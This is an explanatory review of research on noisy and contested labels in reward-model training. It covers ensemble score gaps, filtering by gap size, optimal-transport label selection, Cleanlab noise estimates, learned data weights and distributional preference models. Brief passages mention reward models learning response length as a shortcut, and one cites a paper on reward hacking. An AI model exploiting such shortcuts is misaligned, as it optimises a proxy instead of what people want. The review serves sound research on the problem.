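A developer who doesn't know the flip rate can look for individual labels that seem wrong. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the recorded winner's and averaged the result across the ten models. A negative average means that the models scored the rejected response higher on average, even though they trained on that label.

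Some of these labels look like plain mistakes. When a user asked how to study efficiently for a test, the rater chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap was −5.86. In another pair, both responses asked the user what kind of running plan they wanted, and the average gap was 0.003.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 label a validation set, which they sorted by average gap into groups of 500 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16% of pairs in the lowest group, 54% in the group nearest zero and 96% in the highest. The method can therefore find labels that another judge would also reject. But GPT-4 and the reward models may share biases, such as favoring longer answers, that would lead them to reject the same valid labels.

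The average gap was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, but this isn't an error rate, because honest raters judging close pairs could produce all of it. If two raters agree on 63% of pairs, even a perfect model of the majority's preferences can match at most 75.5% of individual labels, so it must contradict at least 24.5%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reward model on each tenth of the data. The models trained on the two tenths with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on the validation set. This would happen even if every rater had been careful, because selecting the lowest gaps selects labels that go against the prevailing preference, and a model trained only on those labels learns the opposite preference.

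Training loss provides nearly the same information as the score gap. The Bradley-Terry loss exceeds 0.69 exactly when a reward model scores the rejected response higher. Detecting doubtful labels with the loss of a single reward model takes less compute than using an ensemble, but the results depend more on the order of training and on what the model has memorized.

### How removal changes the learned gap

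Suppose 100 raters judge a pair with a true gap of 0.41, and 60 choose A. A detector that always identifies the majority preference flags the 40 votes for B. If the developer deletes or reverses them, the remaining votes are unanimous and the learned gap grows without limit. The same happens when 60 raters firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B.

Random flips make reward gaps too small, but removing every label that contradicts a detector makes them too large. Wang and colleagues' soft-label version is a gentler method that replaces the recorded label with σ of the ensemble's average gap. If annotators prefer A 60% of the time and the ensemble is well calibrated, votes for A and votes for B both become 0.6. An average gap of −5.86 gives a soft label of 0.003, which effectively reverses the recorded label.

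A developer can instead remove whole pairs based on the size of the score gap, without looking at which response won. This doesn't change the vote shares in the remaining pairs, provided the reward model that measures the gaps hasn't memorized the labels.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, train an initial reward model on all the data, calculate the absolute score gap for each pair, and drop pairs whose gap is below a threshold. They argue that a single label is the same for a 55% preference as for a 95% preference, so training on one label per pair gives a different loss from training on the true vote shares. They consider it too expensive to measure those shares directly.

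They conclude that the difference between the two losses is smallest when pairs have large gaps of similar size. But their formula multiplies the average of (1 − p)² by the average of s², where p is the preferred response's share of votes and s is the score gap, as if the two were unrelated. For a single pair, the squared difference between the losses is (1 − p)²s². If p = σ(s), this is zero when the two responses have equal scores and largest at a gap of about 1.28. The argument therefore doesn't show that the closest pairs should be dropped.

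The experiments provide better evidence that the score gap reflects how clear the preference is. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times on fewer than 40%, and it matched the human label less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, it was unanimous on more than half and matched the human label 83% of the time. The method also keeps the 17% of these large-gap pairs where GPT-4 did not match the human label, because it ignores whether the label agrees with the scores.

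Lin and colleagues report that filtering raised "calibrated accuracy" and produced better policies. Calibrated accuracy is the accuracy that a reward model's own score gaps imply. Training on clear pairs widens those gaps, so this measure can rise even if the model ranks responses no better. The policy results are more persuasive, although GPT-4 was again the judge.

### Comparing each label with its neighbors

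*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* looks for labels that disagree with those of similar texts. The labels rate single responses as good or bad rather than comparing two. The method uses optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that finds how to move one distribution onto another with the least total effort. Here, it moves the distribution of recorded labels onto that of the reward model's predictions.

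Training repeats these steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. The reward model predicts a label for every response.
3. The program calculates the cost of matching each label to each prediction, which is the squared distance between the two texts plus the loss from comparing the label with the prediction.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of matches, but has to match only a fraction κ of the total. It leaves out the labels that are most expensive to match.
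5. The reward model trains on the matched labels.

Suppose five nearly identical responses have four "good" labels and one "bad" label, and the reward model gives each response a 90% chance of being good. The loss is about 0.11 for each "good" label and 2.30 for the "bad" label. With κ at 0.8, the solver leaves out the "bad" label. This is right if the rater slipped, but dangerous if four raters overlooked a harmful dose and the fifth noticed it, because a single wrong number hardly changes a response's vector.

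The researchers converted the ratings in three datasets into good and bad labels and flipped 20% of the training labels. They left the test labels unchanged. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the test labels that each method explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Correction for estimated flip rates | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
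| Best of the other methods | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
| Optimal transport | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

Optimal transport did best on all three, though its lead on UltraFeedback was tiny. Most of the gain came from leaving labels out rather than from comparing similar texts. A version that could leave labels out but ignored the distance between texts achieved 83% to 87% of the full method's improvement over ordinary training.

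Policies trained on the resulting rewards were also somewhat safer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score rose from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench and from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT.

These reward model results come from tests in which the researchers flipped labels at random, at rates of 20% or less. Random flips are relatively easy to detect because many fall on responses that are plainly good or bad. Errors from a habit that raters share are much harder to detect, because similar responses get similar wrong labels. The researchers acknowledge that their method may fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the examples that the solver keeps.

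### Can half the labels in a dataset be wrong?

The same paper gives estimates of the noise already present in five datasets:

| Dataset | Labels examined | Labels flagged | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 125,334 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.77% |

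The researchers flagged labels with Cleanlab, an open-source program that compares each label with a classifier's prediction. In the basic version of the method, the classifier hasn't trained on the example it is predicting. The program flags a label when the classifier gives the opposite label at least as much probability as it usually gives that label on examples that carry it. No person checks whether the flagged label is wrong, and the paper doesn't report the classifier or settings used for these estimates.

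A flag can therefore mean that the label is wrong, that the classifier is wrong, or that the question has no clear answer. If a classifier can't tell good responses from bad ones at all, its probabilities for the two groups will overlap almost completely, and this rule can flag about half the labels, which is close to the SHP estimate.

The high figures can't be rates of random flips in comparisons. If 38.97% of HH-RLHF's labels were random flips, no reward model could match more than about 61% of fresh labels, but Zhang and colleagues' model matched 68.1%. At a flip rate of 47.77%, even a perfect model of SHP would match only about 52%.

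The data format may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues count about 160,000 training pairs in HH-RLHF, roughly half the number of labels in the table, so the detector probably evaluated each response separately, with chosen responses labeled good and rejected ones labeled bad. When both responses in a pair are good, one of them still gets a bad label. The detector would flag many of these labels even if every rater chose carefully.

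Low estimates of label noise don't show that a dataset is clean, either. Even with 5% of labels flipped, optimal transport explained only 38% of the variation in HelpSteer's test labels. A model that predicts labels this poorly can't show that the 96% Cleanlab left unflagged are correct.

The researchers experimented on the three datasets with the lowest estimated label noise because they needed trustworthy test labels. They did not test HH-RLHF and SHP, the two datasets that seemed to need cleaning most.

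### Weights learned from a trusted sample

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, collect a small set of trusted comparisons and give every ordinary training example an initial weight of 1. After training a reward model, they calculate how a slight change in each weight would have altered the model's loss on the trusted set. They raise the weights of examples that reduced this loss, lower the weights of those that increased it, and train again. This method does not require them to define an error.

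This method can give less weight to a poor source without anyone labeling it as poor, although it weights individual examples rather than whole sources. The researchers trained on up to 155,577 human votes from Chatbot Arena. In some experiments they mixed in votes that the site had flagged as coming from bots or attackers, or labels from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, so the errors were of kinds that occur in practice rather than random flips.

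Weighting with a trusted set of mathematics, science and coding comparisons reduced the loss on new comparisons of the same kind from 0.663 to 0.557, where guessing would score 0.693. Weighting also restored performance in almost all the tests with bot votes. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human votes improved on the human votes alone only with weighting.

A developer could also use the trusted comparisons as ordinary training data. Driss and colleagues tested several budgets and each time got the best results by using 250 trusted pairs to set the weights and the rest for training.

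The experiments don't show how much of the gain comes from ignoring errors. A careful vote about a poem may get a low weight only because it doesn't help with coding questions. If the trusted set contains only one group's opinions, the method will also tend to give less weight to people who disagree with that group.

Driss and colleagues compared weighting with three methods that score each example's usefulness and keep only the best. The strongest of these, TRAK, had a loss of 0.619, compared with 0.578 for weighting in the same test. When the selection methods kept only a small share of the data, the remaining labels favored longer responses more strongly than the full dataset did, and the reward models could learn to use length as a shortcut.

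Some of these researchers work at Arena, which supplied the votes. The other comparisons here also come from teams testing their own methods. Chowdhury and colleagues left open how their loss compares with reversing suspect labels or adding a margin that depends on the score gap.

### The case for keeping contested pairs

The main objection to filtering is that it removes real disagreement along with the mistakes. A developer who drops every pair that splits raters will have a dataset in which people seem to agree about almost everything. Filtering raters can also remove real disagreement. When Ghafouri and colleagues kept only half of their raters, the harm ratings rose or fell depending on which half they kept.

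A reward model trained without contested pairs still has to score contested responses when it is used to train a policy. It usually compares several answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt, and as the policy improves, many of these will be close in quality or differ mainly in style. The reward model then has to extrapolate from the easier pairs it was trained on. For example, it may have learned from clear pairs that longer answers are better, because the longer answers in those pairs were more complete, and then favor the longer of two complete answers.

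Filtering contested pairs out of the test set hides the disagreement among raters. Suppose raters side with the majority 90% of the time on 60% of the pairs and 55% of the time on the rest. A perfect reward model, which always chooses the response the majority prefers, scores 76% on the full test set. If the developer drops the contested pairs, the same model scores 90%.

Filtering close pairs is easier to defend when nobody has strong feelings about them, because the developer loses little evidence. But a score gap near zero doesn't show whether people are indifferent or firmly disagree, and the developer needs the pairs they disagree on to learn whose preferences the policy will serve.

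### Predicting a distribution of preferences

In 2024, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. The range is meant to capture hidden context, their term for anything that affects the choice but is missing from the data, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed.

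In one version, each response's score is normally distributed with its own mean and variance, and Thurstone's formula for uncorrelated scores gives the probability that one response is chosen over the other.

A response would get a small variance if everyone finds it acceptable and a large one if some people love it and others hate it. A developer can then train the policy to avoid responses whose average score is high but whose lowest scores are very low.

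The same formula describes one person's changing impressions, so the labels alone don't show what a large variance means. A 60% vote for A fits a difference in means of 0.36 with variances of 1 just as well as a difference of 3.6 with variances of 100. Comparisons with other responses can narrow this down, but many datasets compare each response only once.

Some other reward models that use probability distributions don't address disagreement between people. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) treats the hidden features of each response and the value of each feature as uncertain. The resulting spread describes uncertainty about a single shared score, and the formulas contain no term for the rater.

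A model that records which rater gave each label can learn that one person usually prefers short answers and another long ones. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* uses this approach, which requires rater identities and enough labels from each person to learn their tastes.
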